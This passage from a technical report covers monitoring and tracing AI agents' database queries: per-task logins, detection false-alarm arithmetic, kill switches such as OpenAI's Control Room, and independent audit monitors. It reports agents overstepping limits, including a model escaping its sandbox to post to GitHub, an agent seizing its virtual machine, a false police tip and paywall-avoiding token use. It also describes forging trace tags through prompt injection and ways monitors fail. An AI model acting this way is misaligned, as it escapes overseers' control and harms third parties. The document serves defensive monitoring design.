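The settings for `support_agent` avoid most of this overhead because pgAudit records only that login's queries. But if the agent finds and uses another account's password, pgAudit won't record the queries it runs under that account. The retailer should therefore also log every connection to the database, whichever login it uses. This adds little to the log because a pool opens few connections and each takes only a short entry.

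## Tracing a query back to an agent, a user and a task

Even a complete log of statements may not show who was behind them. Suppose the retailer adds a reporting agent that compiles order figures for its staff, and both agents use one connection pool with the login `shop_app`. One morning, they work for three users: customer 48213, customer 51907 and an employee named Dana. Between them, the agents read customer 48213's orders five times, each time over a different connection from the pool. In simplified form, the database's log contains:

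```
10:02:11  shop_app  10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
10:05:37  shop_app  10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
10:09:20  shop_app  10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
10:11:46  shop_app  10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
10:14:03  shop_app  10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
```

Apart from the time, the five entries are identical. The address is the MCP server's, which both agents use. The events behind the entries were quite different:

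| Time | Agent | Working for | Reason for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Support | Customer 48213 | A missing parcel |
| 10:05 | Support | Customer 51907 | The customer wrote "I am customer 48213" |
| 10:09 | Support | Dana | A refund for customer 48213 |
| 10:11 | Reporting | Dana | A report on late deliveries |
| 10:14 | Reporting | Customer 48213, through the support agent | A check on the courier's delays |

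Only the 10:05 query disclosed data to the wrong person, and an investigator couldn't pick it out from the database's log.

### What a correct login leaves out

The log is accurate, since `shop_app` did run all five statements. But Varonis' *Why AI Agents Are Making Database Activity Monitoring Critical Again* (2026) points out that the identity that runs a statement is often no longer the one that decided to run it. Investigators could once ask the operator or look up the change request, but `shop_app` has no operator behind it to ask.

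Shared logins made it hard to trace a query to a user long before agents existed. Oracle's *Preserving User Identity in Multitiered Environments*, an older guide to web applications, has a section titled "Who Is the Real User?" With a conventional application, an investigator can at least read the code to learn why it sends a statement. An agent chooses its queries during a task, so the investigator needs to know which task a query came from.

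A personal login can be misleading too. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe the experience of Datadog, a monitoring company. A log may show that an engineer's token read customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent made the request. Datadog's researchers also found that a project's configuration could make coding agents run code before the developer had typed anything, and the log might then attribute that code's actions to the developer. Levine and colleagues recommend distinguishing between whoever started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service authenticated.

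### Ways to carry an identity to the database

The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own login. This distinguishes the first three entries from the last two, provided that neither agent can use the other's password, but it doesn't identify the user or the task.

Proxy authentication also identifies the user. In Oracle's database, the MCP server logs in under its own name and then opens a session for Dana. An administrator must first allow that server to connect on her behalf, and the audit can cover what the server does for her. By default, the database relies on the server's check of who Dana is, but an administrator can require her credentials as well. Dana needs an identity that the database or a company directory recognises, so the method suits employees better than 2 million customers. Oracle says that opening or closing such a session in WebLogic, its application server,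 also clears the statement cache, which removes part of the benefit of a connection pool.

Delegated tokens can name both the user and the agent. They use OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access on a user's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension that would work as follows for Dana's report:

1. Dana signs in, and the company's identity service issues a token in her name.
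2. The reporting agent's harness sends the identity service Dana's token and a token of its own.
3. The identity service checks both and issues a new token for the database.
4. The database checks the new token's signature and reads the names in it.

The main fields of the new token might be:

```
{
  "aud": "orders-db",
  "sub": "dana@retailer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "reporting-agent" }
}
```

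The first `sub` is the user, Dana, and `act` contains the agent acting for her. If the harness sends only Dana's token, the new token names only her, so nobody can tell the agent's queries from her own. This is called impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes it as common among current agents and blames it for gaps in accountability.

This works only if the database accepts tokens. Oracle's *How the Database Server Manages an End-User Security Context* describes a database that checks the signatures and expiry dates of the user's and the application's tokens. The database then attaches the user's identity to the pooled connection until the application releases the connection. According to Oracle's *Audit End-User Activity*, each audit entry then contains the user's name and an identifier for that combination of tokens and roles. If Dana's two agents had separate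 application tokens, their entries should therefore have different identifiers.

The remaining two methods attach a label to the connection or the query. Session variables such as `app.customer_id` in the row-level policy can also hold a user's name, as 2ndQuadrant's *Application users vs. Row Level Security* shows. A trace identifier goes into the SQL itself, as a comment that the database ignores. Prisma's *SQL comments*, the documentation for a database toolkit, gives an example whose tag would look like this on the retailer's query:

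```
SELECT order_id, status, shipped_on
FROM orders WHERE customer_id = $1
/*traceparent='00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-
b9c7c989f97918e1-01'*/
```

The longest part of the tag is the same for every step of one request, so an investigator can search the harness log for that part and find the conversation. But Prisma adds the tag only when tracing is on and the tracing software has sampled that request. If the retailer traced one request in ten, about 54,000 of its 60,000 daily queries would have no tag.

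### Asserted and verified identity

Session variables and comments contain whatever the application writes, and the application can write the wrong value even without an attack. Suppose the MCP server sets the user to Dana and doesn't clear the value. If the connection's next task belongs to customer 51907, that customer's queries are labelled with Dana's name. `SET LOCAL`, as in the row-level policy, avoids this. A plain `SET` is especially risky when PgBouncer, a connection pooler for PostgreSQL, runs in the mode that can give a client a different connection for each transaction.

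An attacker can also forge a tag. With `run_query`, an attacker's message could cause the model to add a comment containing another task's trace identifier. If the MCP server appends the real tag at the end, the statement has two tags, and a monitor that reads the first one attributes the query to the wrong task. An attacker with the login's password can write any tag. The monitor still records the statement reliably in these cases, but the name it takes from the tag is only as trustworthy as the application.

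A trusted procedure could set the value at login, before the application runs any query. Vondra notes in *Are new connection/security features in order, given connection pooling?* that Oracle's older row-level security usually did this, but that the approach doesn't work with a connection pool because each connection logs in only once.

The table compares what a service other than the MCP server has checked with what an attacker who controlled that server could still do.

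| Evidence | What another service has checked | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Login per agent | The database checked the agent's password | Query for any user under the agent's name |
| Proxy authentication | The database checked that the server may act for the named user | Name any user the server may act for |
| User's token | An identity service checked the user and signed the token | Use the token of anyone whose task is in progress |
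| Session variable | Nothing | Write any value |
| SQL comment | Nothing | Write any value |
| Login per task | The issuer checked the user, agent and task | Swap the logins of tasks in progress |

The same product can offer both kinds of evidence. If the application supplies only a user name, Oracle's database checks the application's token and confirms that the user exists, but not that the user has signed in.

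Tags are still worth having because they take little effort to add and help with the many investigations in which an honest agent made a mistake. They are weak evidence when the application itself is under suspicion or when an employee disputes that a query was theirs.

### A login for each task

A credential broker or similar service outside the application can issue a new database login for every task. HashiCorp makes Vault, a secret manager that creates such logins on request and removes them when they expire. It notes that a unique username lets an investigator trace a query to one instance of a service. If the retailer requested a login for each task, the username would identify the task as well:

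1. Customer 48213 signs in to the shop and opens a chat. The sign-in system sends the issuer a signed message with the customer number, the agent and a new task number, 1041.
2. The issuer checks the signature and the agent's own credential. It creates the login `t1041_support`, valid for ten minutes, and records all these details in its own log.
3. The MCP server connects with this login and runs the task's queries.
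4. The issuer deletes the login when the task ends or the ten minutes are up.

The MCP server can't choose which user the login stands for, but if the issuer took the customer number from the harness, a compromised harness could request a login for any customer. The log would then look verified even though nobody had checked the user. A compromised MCP server that held logins for two tasks could also run one task's query under the other's login. The retailer can prevent this by running a separate MCP server process for each task and giving it only that task's login.

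The new login also improves the row-level policy, which can look up the customer by login name instead of `app.customer_id`. The agent can change `app.customer_id` but not its login name. However, a new login would not inherit the pgAudit settings of `support_agent`, because PostgreSQL passes a role's permissions on to its members but not its settings. The retailer has to apply the pgAudit settings to every new login or switch them on for the whole database.

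The main cost is that tasks can no longer share connections. As Heroku explains, a PgBouncer pool consists of the connections that one database user makes to one database. A new login therefore needs a new pool. For setups where each user has a separate login, PgBouncer gives this upper limit on connections to the database:

```
pool size × databases × users
```

If a support task lasts two minutes on average, about 17 of the retailer's 12,000 daily tasks are in progress at a time. With a separate login for each task, PgBouncer's default of 20 connections per pool would in theory allow 340 connections, compared with 20 for a shared login. Setting the limit to one connection per task lowers the total to about 17, although it would be several times higher at busy hours.

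Each task also has to wait for a new connection. If opening one took 50 milliseconds, customers would wait a combined ten minutes a day, which hardly matters in a support chat. The delay would matter much more in a web shop that handles thousands of short requests a second. pganalyze, which makes monitoring software for PostgreSQL, says separate database users are clearly better for security but complicated to manage. The retailer could limit the work by using per-task logins only for customer data and keeping a shared pool for stock levels and product descriptions. Oracle's tokens avoid the problem because one pool can serve many verified users.

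### When one agent calls another

At 10:14, the support agent asked the reporting agent about the courier's delays, and the reporting agent queried the database. To explain that query, the record has to keep the customer who started the task, both agents in order, the login that the database authenticated and a task number that stays the same throughout. A token can hold the user and the agents by nesting one `act` field inside another:

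```
{
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reporting-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current agent, and earlier agents are nested inside it. Jones and colleagues call the earlier agents "informational only", and a service must ignore them when it decides whether to grant access. The nested record helps an investigator, but under this standard the database can't refuse a query on the grounds that a particular earlier agent passed the request on.

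Tracing often fails where one agent hands work to the next. *AIP* (2026) examines A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, and finds that agents declare their own identities and that no mechanism verifies or records a hand-over. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two shortcuts developers commonly take when they apply unmodified OAuth to agents. If the reporting agent replays the customer's token, the log identifies the customer but neither agent. If it uses a permanent key of its own, the log identifies the reporting agent but not the customer.

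Even correct tokens can leave gaps in the trace. *HDP* (2026) notes that every exchange creates a new token, and proposes a single token to which each agent adds an entry. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) observes that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the path across several exchanges. Its proposed remedy is still a draft, so the retailer can't assume that a courier's agents would follow it. Rashidi describes a formal proof that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it.

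The last step, from the MCP server to the database, can also lose the chain, because a database that accepts only passwords can't accept the token. According to Oracle's older guide, proxy authentication is limited to three tiers, so it can't cover a chain with several intermediate servers. A per-task login avoids this problem by keeping the chain in the issuer's log and sending the database only a username.

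Recording a chain of hand-overs doesn't limit what each agent can access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that permissions should narrow at each hand-over, and that existing tokens don't enforce this. The reporting agent can read all orders when it works for Dana. If it kept that access when the support agent called it, a customer could obtain other people's orders even though every hand-over was recorded. For task 1041, the issuer should therefore give the reporting agent a login that can read only customer 48213's orders.

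### The five queries with per-task logins

With these logins, the morning's log would look like this:

```
10:02:11  t1041_support  10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
10:05:37  t1042_support  10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  0 rows
10:09:20  t1043_support  10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
10:11:46  t1044_report   10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
10:14:03  t1041_report   10.0.4.7  READ orders  48213  3 rows
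```

The issuer's log supplies the rest:

| Login | Working for | Called by | Orders it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| `t1041_support` | Customer 48213 | – | Customer 48213's |
| `t1042_support` | Customer 51907 | – | Customer 51907's |
| `t1043_support` | Dana | – | Customer 48213's |
| `t1044_report` | Dana | – | All |
| `t1041_report` | Customer 48213 | `t1041_support` | Customer 48213's |

The 10:05 query now stands out because it requested customer 48213's orders during a task for customer 51907. The row-level policy kept it from returning any rows. The two entries for task 1041 also show that the reporting agent's query began with customer 48213's chat. An investigator still can't tell from the logs whether customer 51907 typed the false claim or someone else had taken over the account. To find out, they need the harness's record of the conversation and the shop's sign-in records.

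The issuer's log must be kept for as long as the database's. In the forum thread *User and passwords for postgresql-database-plugin*, a Vault user asks how to audit someone's queries after Vault has removed the expired login. The answer is to rely on Vault's audit log and whatever auditing the database has. HashiCorp adds that the database doesn't store Vault's identifier for the login, and that an investigator must convert the username into a keyed hash to find it in Vault's log. If the retailer deleted the issuer's log after a month, nobody could connect the removed account `t1042_support` to customer 51907.

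## Detecting harmful queries and stopping them in time

Per-task logins make the 10:05 query traceable, but nobody would have looked without a reason to suspect it. The retailer's support agent alone sends 60,000 queries a day, so software has to select the few that a person should examine. Some harmful queries also finish within seconds, before a person can step in.

### Methods of detection

The simplest method is for the monitor to parse each statement and check it against fixed rules that the retailer wrote in advance. For example, the rules could forbid `support_agent` from naming the `payments` table, sending a `DELETE` without a filter or receiving more than 100 rows. A monitor in the query's path can check the first two rules before the statement runs. It can check the row limit only as rows come back, but a database proxy could count them in transit and cut the connection at row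 101.

Rules miss cases that their author didn't foresee. For example, `DELETE FROM orders WHERE true` has a filter but deletes every order. To catch it, a proxy could first request PostgreSQL's plan for the statement, which estimates how many rows would be affected without running the statement.

A query fingerprint groups statements that differ only in their values. The monitor replaces each value with a placeholder, evens out the spacing and computes a short code from the result. Requests for customers 48213 and 48214 both become:

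```
SELECT order_id, status, shipped_on
FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ?
```

The narrow tool `get_orders` always produces this fingerprint. If another one appears under the tool's login, someone has probably changed the tool, exploited a bug in it or stolen its password. With `run_query`, legitimate queries produce new fingerprints all day. A fingerprint also omits the customer number, so it can't distinguish the 10:05 query from the harmless ones around it.

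A learned profile describes how a login usually behaves. Over several weeks, the monitor records which tables the login reads, when it connects, how often it sends queries and how many rows it receives. It then scores each new query by how far it departs from that history. This suits a conventional application, whose queries change only when a programmer changes them. For an agent that writes new SQL for each task, unfamiliar queries are normal, and a new model or a reworded instruction can suddenly change its usual pattern. Error rates from tests on conventional applications are therefore a poor guide to how well a profile would work on agents.

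Per-task logins also make profiling harder, because `t1042_support` exists for ten minutes and has no history. The retailer would have to build one profile for all support tasks, and should base it on features that vary less than the SQL text, such as the tables and the number of different customers in each task.

A decoy is a record or table that no legitimate task needs. The retailer could add 1,000 invented customers to its 2 million real ones and raise an alert whenever a query returns one of them. Someone who copied the orders of 20,000 random customers would copy those of about ten decoys, but an agent that read the orders of one wrong customer would almost certainly not hit a decoy. The monitor has to read the returned rows to detect these records. A proxy can do this, but pgAudit logs only the number of rows. A decoy table named `customers_backup` also works with pgAudit, because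 the table's name appears in the logged statement. The reporting agent reads all orders, so it would need a view that excludes the invented customers, or every report would raise an alert.

Session totals catch harm that builds up across many queries, such as copying the orders slowly with queries that each stay within the row limit. A support task might normally return 15 rows about one customer, so the monitor could raise an alert when a task passes 200 rows or reads a second customer's data. An attacker can stay under the alert threshold by spreading queries across many chats, so the retailer also needs daily totals for each customer account and for the agent as a whole.

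OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar change, in which the company added monitoring of an agent's whole course of action after a long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. In one internal evaluation, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish results on GitHub, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack. Many of the steps in such an attempt could look like ordinary debugging when viewed individually.

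### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose one query in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful queries and 0.1% of harmless ones. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. Over a day, they produce:

```
harmful queries:  60,000 × 0.00001      = 0.6
true alerts:      0.6 × 0.9             = 0.54
false alerts:     about 60,000 × 0.001  = 60
share real:       0.54 / (0.54 + 60)    = 0.9%
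```

About one alert in 112 is real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take five hours a day, and a real one would arrive roughly every two days. Claude Code's users paid less attention as approval prompts accumulated, and the retailer's staff would probably do the same.

Even a detector that caught every harmful query would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.9% to 1%. The false-alarm rate matters far more because it applies to nearly all of the 60,000 queries. For half the alerts to be real, that rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

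Grouping by session can achieve this in favourable conditions. Suppose the monitor raises an alert only when it flags at least two of a task's five queries, and each harmful task contains five harmful queries. There are then 0.12 harmful tasks a day on average, and the monitor catches nearly all of them. If false alarms occur at random, two occur in the same task only about 0.12 times a day, so about half the alerts are real.

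But false alarms probably aren't spread randomly across tasks. One customer's unusual but honest request may cause the agent to send five unusual queries. If all false alarms cluster this way, 12 innocent tasks a day raise an alert and the share of alerts that are real is back to 1%, although staff have 12 cases to read instead of 60. The two-query condition also almost always misses an attack that needs only one query.

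The retailer could instead send a flagged query to a person only if it returned more than 100 rows. Assume that 1% of false alarms and 80% of true alarms meet this condition.

| What raises an alert | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged query | 60 | 0.54 | 0.9% |
| Two flagged queries in a task, random false alarms | 0.12 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Two flagged queries in a task, clustered false alarms | 12 | 0.12 | 1% |
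| A flagged query that returned over 100 rows | 0.6 | 0.43 | 42% |

With the strict rule, staff would read roughly one alert a day. The monitor would catch 72% of harmful queries instead of 90%, and it would miss a query that disclosed three rows to the wrong customer. A separate rule would catch that case, with very few false alarms, by comparing the customer number in each query with the issuer's record for that login.

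The retailer can measure its own false alarm rate by running the detector over a month of logged queries. To measure the detection rate, it can add 100 harmful test queries to a copy of the log and run the detector on that. If the detector finds 90 of them, its detection rate for queries of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. A real attacker may write queries that the testers didn't think of.

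Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. It is reassuring that the scan found all four, but four cases are too few to establish how often it would miss one.

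An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because its transcript was not in the set that Anthropic searched, so a better detector would not have helped. SecurityWeek also reports that the missing batch was discovered only when Anthropic was compiling material for METR. The retailer's monitor would also miss harmful queries if an agent reached the database by a route that the monitor doesn't record.

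Review by a model also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needs of the monitored work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The retailer could keep the added computing very low by having a model review only the 60 flagged queries, as in Anthropic's second stage.

### How much data leaves before a query stops

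The loss from a query that copies data depends on its speed and on how long it keeps running:

```
loss = rate × (detection delay + stopping delay)
```

Suppose a query returns 10,000 records a second, the monitor takes 60 seconds to detect it and the retailer takes another 5 seconds to stop it. The loss is 10,000 × 65 = 650,000 records. At that speed, the query would return all of a 2-million-record table in 200 seconds, so an alert read after five minutes would come too late to protect any of it.

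The same formula gives the longest delay that the retailer can afford:

```
longest delay = acceptable loss / rate
```

If the retailer accepts a loss of at most 1,000 records, it has a tenth of a second to detect and stop this query, which is too little time for a person to respond. Whenever detecting and stopping a query would take longer than the loss limit allows, the retailer has to block the query before it runs or reduce the rate at which data can leave.

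Limits on rows and queries reduce the rate. The table uses the support agent's average of 42 queries a minute and the same 65-second delay.

| Limit | Records a second | Loss in 65 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None, one large query | 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 100 rows per query | 70 | 4,550 |
| One customer's orders per query, about 3 rows | 2.1 | About 140 |

A row limit gives the monitor time to detect and stop harmful queries. At 100 rows per query and the agent's average query rate, copying all 2 million records would take about eight hours. An attacker would query faster, so this estimate holds only if the MCP server also caps the number of queries per minute.

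Destructive statements need to be blocked even when they arrive slowly, because a single statement can do all the damage. A response with a total delay of 65 seconds would have come 56 seconds after the nine-second deletion at PocketOS had finished.

If the retailer blocked every query the detector flagged, instead of only raising an alert, it would refuse about 60 legitimate queries a day, and up to 60 customers would get a worse answer or none. It therefore makes sense to block queries that break strict rules, which legitimate tasks almost never do, and to have a person review queries with uncertain scores.

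Other designs fall between the two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that can block an action before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running agent can pause a session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. A pause would suit the retailer's reporting agent, because Dana could check the query and continue. A customer in the support chat shouldn't be able to resume a paused session, since the customer may be the attacker.

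### Incidents that took weeks or months to find

A detection delay of 60 seconds would be very short compared with those in recent incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups cases into four categories, from running commands through a software flaw to getting around limits on a web tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case in detail. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later.

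Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that also puts the discovery of the incidents in late September. The police learned of the tip only in the week of 9 October and called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In the police case, the tip had been flagged as spam and never forwarded to the crime centre, so a simple filter at the receiving end did more to stop it than Anthropic's monitoring did.

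Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos 5, working for an Anthropic researcher, found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. The model used a token to query the database behind the dashboard without paying the fee for the data. Because the token was valid, checking the login alone would not have revealed a problem. A rule that allowed only queries matching the dashboard's own query fingerprints might have caught it.

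Some of Anthropic's more serious incidents stayed hidden for longer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers three break-ins, the earliest from April, which the company found after it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. A fourth break-in dates from January, and the company identified it in August. These delays show that a complete record can go unread for months if nothing searches it as it arrives. They all come from testing and internal use at one company, so they can't be used to estimate how long detection would take for customer-support agents.

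### Ways to stop an agent

Once the retailer decides to stop an agent, it can act at several places, and none of them stops everything.

| Action | Effect on a query that is already running | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the database session | Stops it | The agent can open a new session |
| Disable the login | None | Sessions that are already open |
| Close the network exit | None at the database | Queries over the internal network |
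| Halt the model | None | Scripts and queries that the model has already started |

Ending the session is the only one of these that directly stops the flow of rows. In PostgreSQL, it also undoes a deletion if the transaction has not yet committed. But the connection pool would normally reconnect within moments, so an administrator, or a response program with the necessary rights, should disable the login first:

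```
ALTER ROLE t1042_support NOLOGIN;

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 't1042_support';
```

When each task has its own login, these commands affect only one chat. Running them on the shared login `shop_app` would cut off every customer and the reporting agent, so staff would probably hesitate. Per-task logins therefore shorten the delay in stopping a query as well as improving attribution.

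Once rows have reached the sandbox, closing the network exit can keep them from going further. The firewall has to drop existing connections as well as refuse new ones, or an upload in progress will finish. Halting the model prevents it from choosing another route after the first one closes. If it suspects theft, the retailer could run all four actions from one script, starting with the database.

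### OpenAI's Control Room

In September, OpenAI's monitor detected the training run in which a model reached an outside chatbot, and a person acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. At 10,000 records a second, an agent could copy 90 million records in that time.

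OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that the company built to stop models faster. OpenAI announced it on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives a job ID, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run).
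2. The job sends this ID with each request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and only then generates output.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped, and the engine refuses the job's next request.

OpenAI says output halts within 35 seconds of the decision to stop. It attributes the delay to cached authorisations, which are probably why an engine can act briefly on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. The company is trying to eliminate the delay.

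The check sits in the inference engines because OpenAI's research jobs run on many separate, frequently changing programs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI considers such programs unsuitable for critical safeguards, while the engines share a few uniform code paths. The stop order doesn't rely on the job to carry it out, so a faulty job can't ignore it. Control Room covers only research systems. OpenAI's public services already have other ways to take a model offline.

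Control Room also fails closed, so if it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this applied first to research on frontier models, with the rest due to follow within days. It also reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system.

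Halting the model does not stop the job's own code, so a script copying the retailer's orders would keep running. Even a script that needed the model for every step could copy up to 350,000 records in 35 seconds at the rate above, so Control Room would be no substitute for ending the database session.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the 35 seconds begin when the stop instruction arrives, so they don't include the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. A faster switch would have made no difference in June, when OpenAI's staff chose not to stop the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

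The retailer rents its model, so it can't change the inference engine, but it could send all model requests through a gateway that checks each task number against a list of stopped tasks. It should also decide in advance which alerts stop a task without a person's approval. To measure the whole delay, it can have a test agent read decoy records in a loop and time how long the agent keeps receiving rows after the first one.

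## Why the monitor should be independent of the application

Detection rules and stop orders can act only on activity that a monitor has recorded. If the support agent read 5,000 orders and its harness logged none of those reads, no rule applied to the harness log could raise an alert. The argument for independent monitoring is that if an agent can query data whose loss or disclosure would cause harm, at least one record of its queries should come from a monitor that the application can't mislead, alter or switch off. The application here includes the harness, its tools and the retailer's business logic.

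The application's own log can still be useful, and an independent monitor can still be wrong or incomplete. The database's native audit log can count as independent, so the monitor doesn't have to be another company's product. A purchased product that only collects entries from the harness is not independent.

### Degrees of independence

A monitor can be independent of the application in some respects and dependent in others. Five questions help to grade it:

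- Data source: does the monitor capture the query itself, or only what the application reports about it?
- Privileges: could someone who controls the application use its rights to change or stop the monitor?
- Administration: do different people configure the two?
- Storage: does the monitor keep its records where the application can't write?
- Failure: does the monitor keep working when the application breaks down?

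The table lists grades for five monitors, including an MCP gateway, a program that passes tool calls from the harness to MCP servers and can log or refuse them. The grades apply to a setup in which the harness logs to its own disk, the gateway and the database proxy each run on their own machine, the database's log stays on the database server, and the sensor on that server sends its records elsewhere.

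| Monitor | Data source | Privileges | Administration | Storage | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| MCP gateway | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Database proxy | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Native audit log | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Host sensor | High | High | High | High | High |

The retailer could raise the harness log's storage grade by sending each entry to another system immediately, but the harness would still determine which entries are sent. The gateway receives tool calls directly but not the SQL that the MCP server then generates, and the agent's developers may well configure the gateway themselves. A faulty agent that floods the gateway or the proxy with requests could bring it down along with the application.

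The native audit log gets only a medium grade for privileges because a superuser can switch it off. The host sensor gets high grades, but customers can't install one on a managed database.

A single weakness can defeat a monitor's other safeguards. For example, if the proxy records every statement but the agent's developers can delete the proxy's log files, a developer could still hide a mistake.

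The grades also depend on whom the retailer suspects. The native audit log is fairly independent of the support agent but not of the database's administrators. Sysdig, which sells kernel-based monitoring software, argues for "observability at a level the agent itself cannot influence". Which level that is depends on how much of the system the agent controls. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, so it could have disabled a sensor in that machine's kernel, though a sensor on the physical host might have kept working.

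### Principles from operating-system security

The argument for such a monitor comes from research on operating systems. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and some of these users wrote their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main threat as a malicious user who has legitimate access and attacks the system from inside by programming it. Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, and so much of that code ran with unrestricted rights that nobody could practically verify it.

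Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with what the program's user may do. He set three conditions:

1. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can certify a system whose checks someone can alter.
2. The system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own programs.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can establish that it is correct.

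Like the malicious user, an agent has a valid login and can write programs, whatever it is trying to do. Anderson also observed that restricting users to fixed transactions reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because they can still probe the system with nonsensical parameters. The same applies to an agent whose only tool is `get_orders`.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles. One, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and to have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Another, separation of privilege, requires two keys for one action, as with bank safe-deposit boxes, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the data.

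Both works are about enforcement mechanisms, which allow or block access. A monitor that only records does neither, so the principles apply to it with some changes.

For a monitor, complete mediation means that every query must leave a record. A recording failure is harder to notice than a permission failure. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a mechanism that must explicitly grant permission tends to fail by refusing it, and users soon complain. When a recorder fails, queries still succeed, and the gap in the log can be mistaken for a period of low activity.

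The tamper-proof condition has to cover more for a record than for an access check, which is finished once it allows or refuses the access. The record has to remain intact for months after the query.

The condition on size fits DAM products least well, because they interpret the protocols and SQL of many databases and so aren't small. The retailer can still apply the condition to the component that copies and stores each statement, and leave parsing and alerts to separate software whose faults can't damage the record.

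Applying separation of privilege to the logs protects the evidence of a query. If the database administrators control the native audit log and the security team controls the proxy's records, no one person can erase a query from both. The query still runs, though, so this separation doesn't protect the data from a thief who doesn't mind being discovered.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording tampering could replace preventing it. They wrote that computer systems rarely relied on recording because a clever attacker could undo both the damage and the records of tampering stored inside the system. Their objection applies to records the attacker can reach, which is a reason to keep them outside the system.

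James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) applied similar reasoning to logging, noting that programmers could often read database files directly without leaving any trace in the application's logs. It also described a clandestine user who has seized control of a machine and can stop it from recording what they do. Analysts would struggle to detect this from the machine's own records, because they would have to notice that entries are missing.

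The proposed remedy was an independent audit trail for each major component. An intruder moving across a network would then have to subvert every component between the point of entry and the target to hide the intrusion. The drawback, according to the report, is more work for the people who compile and use the records.

Auditors can also use separate records to answer different questions. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a US publication, recommends that auditors be able to follow either a person or an object, such as every access by John or every access to the nuclear reactor file. The harness log covers one agent's actions, so the retailer needs a record from the database to find everyone who read the `orders` table.

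### How an application's own log fails

An application's log can fail in four ways. An action can take a path that the log doesn't cover, someone can alter the log, one fault can disable both the application and its log, or the log can contain the agent's account of an action instead of the action itself.

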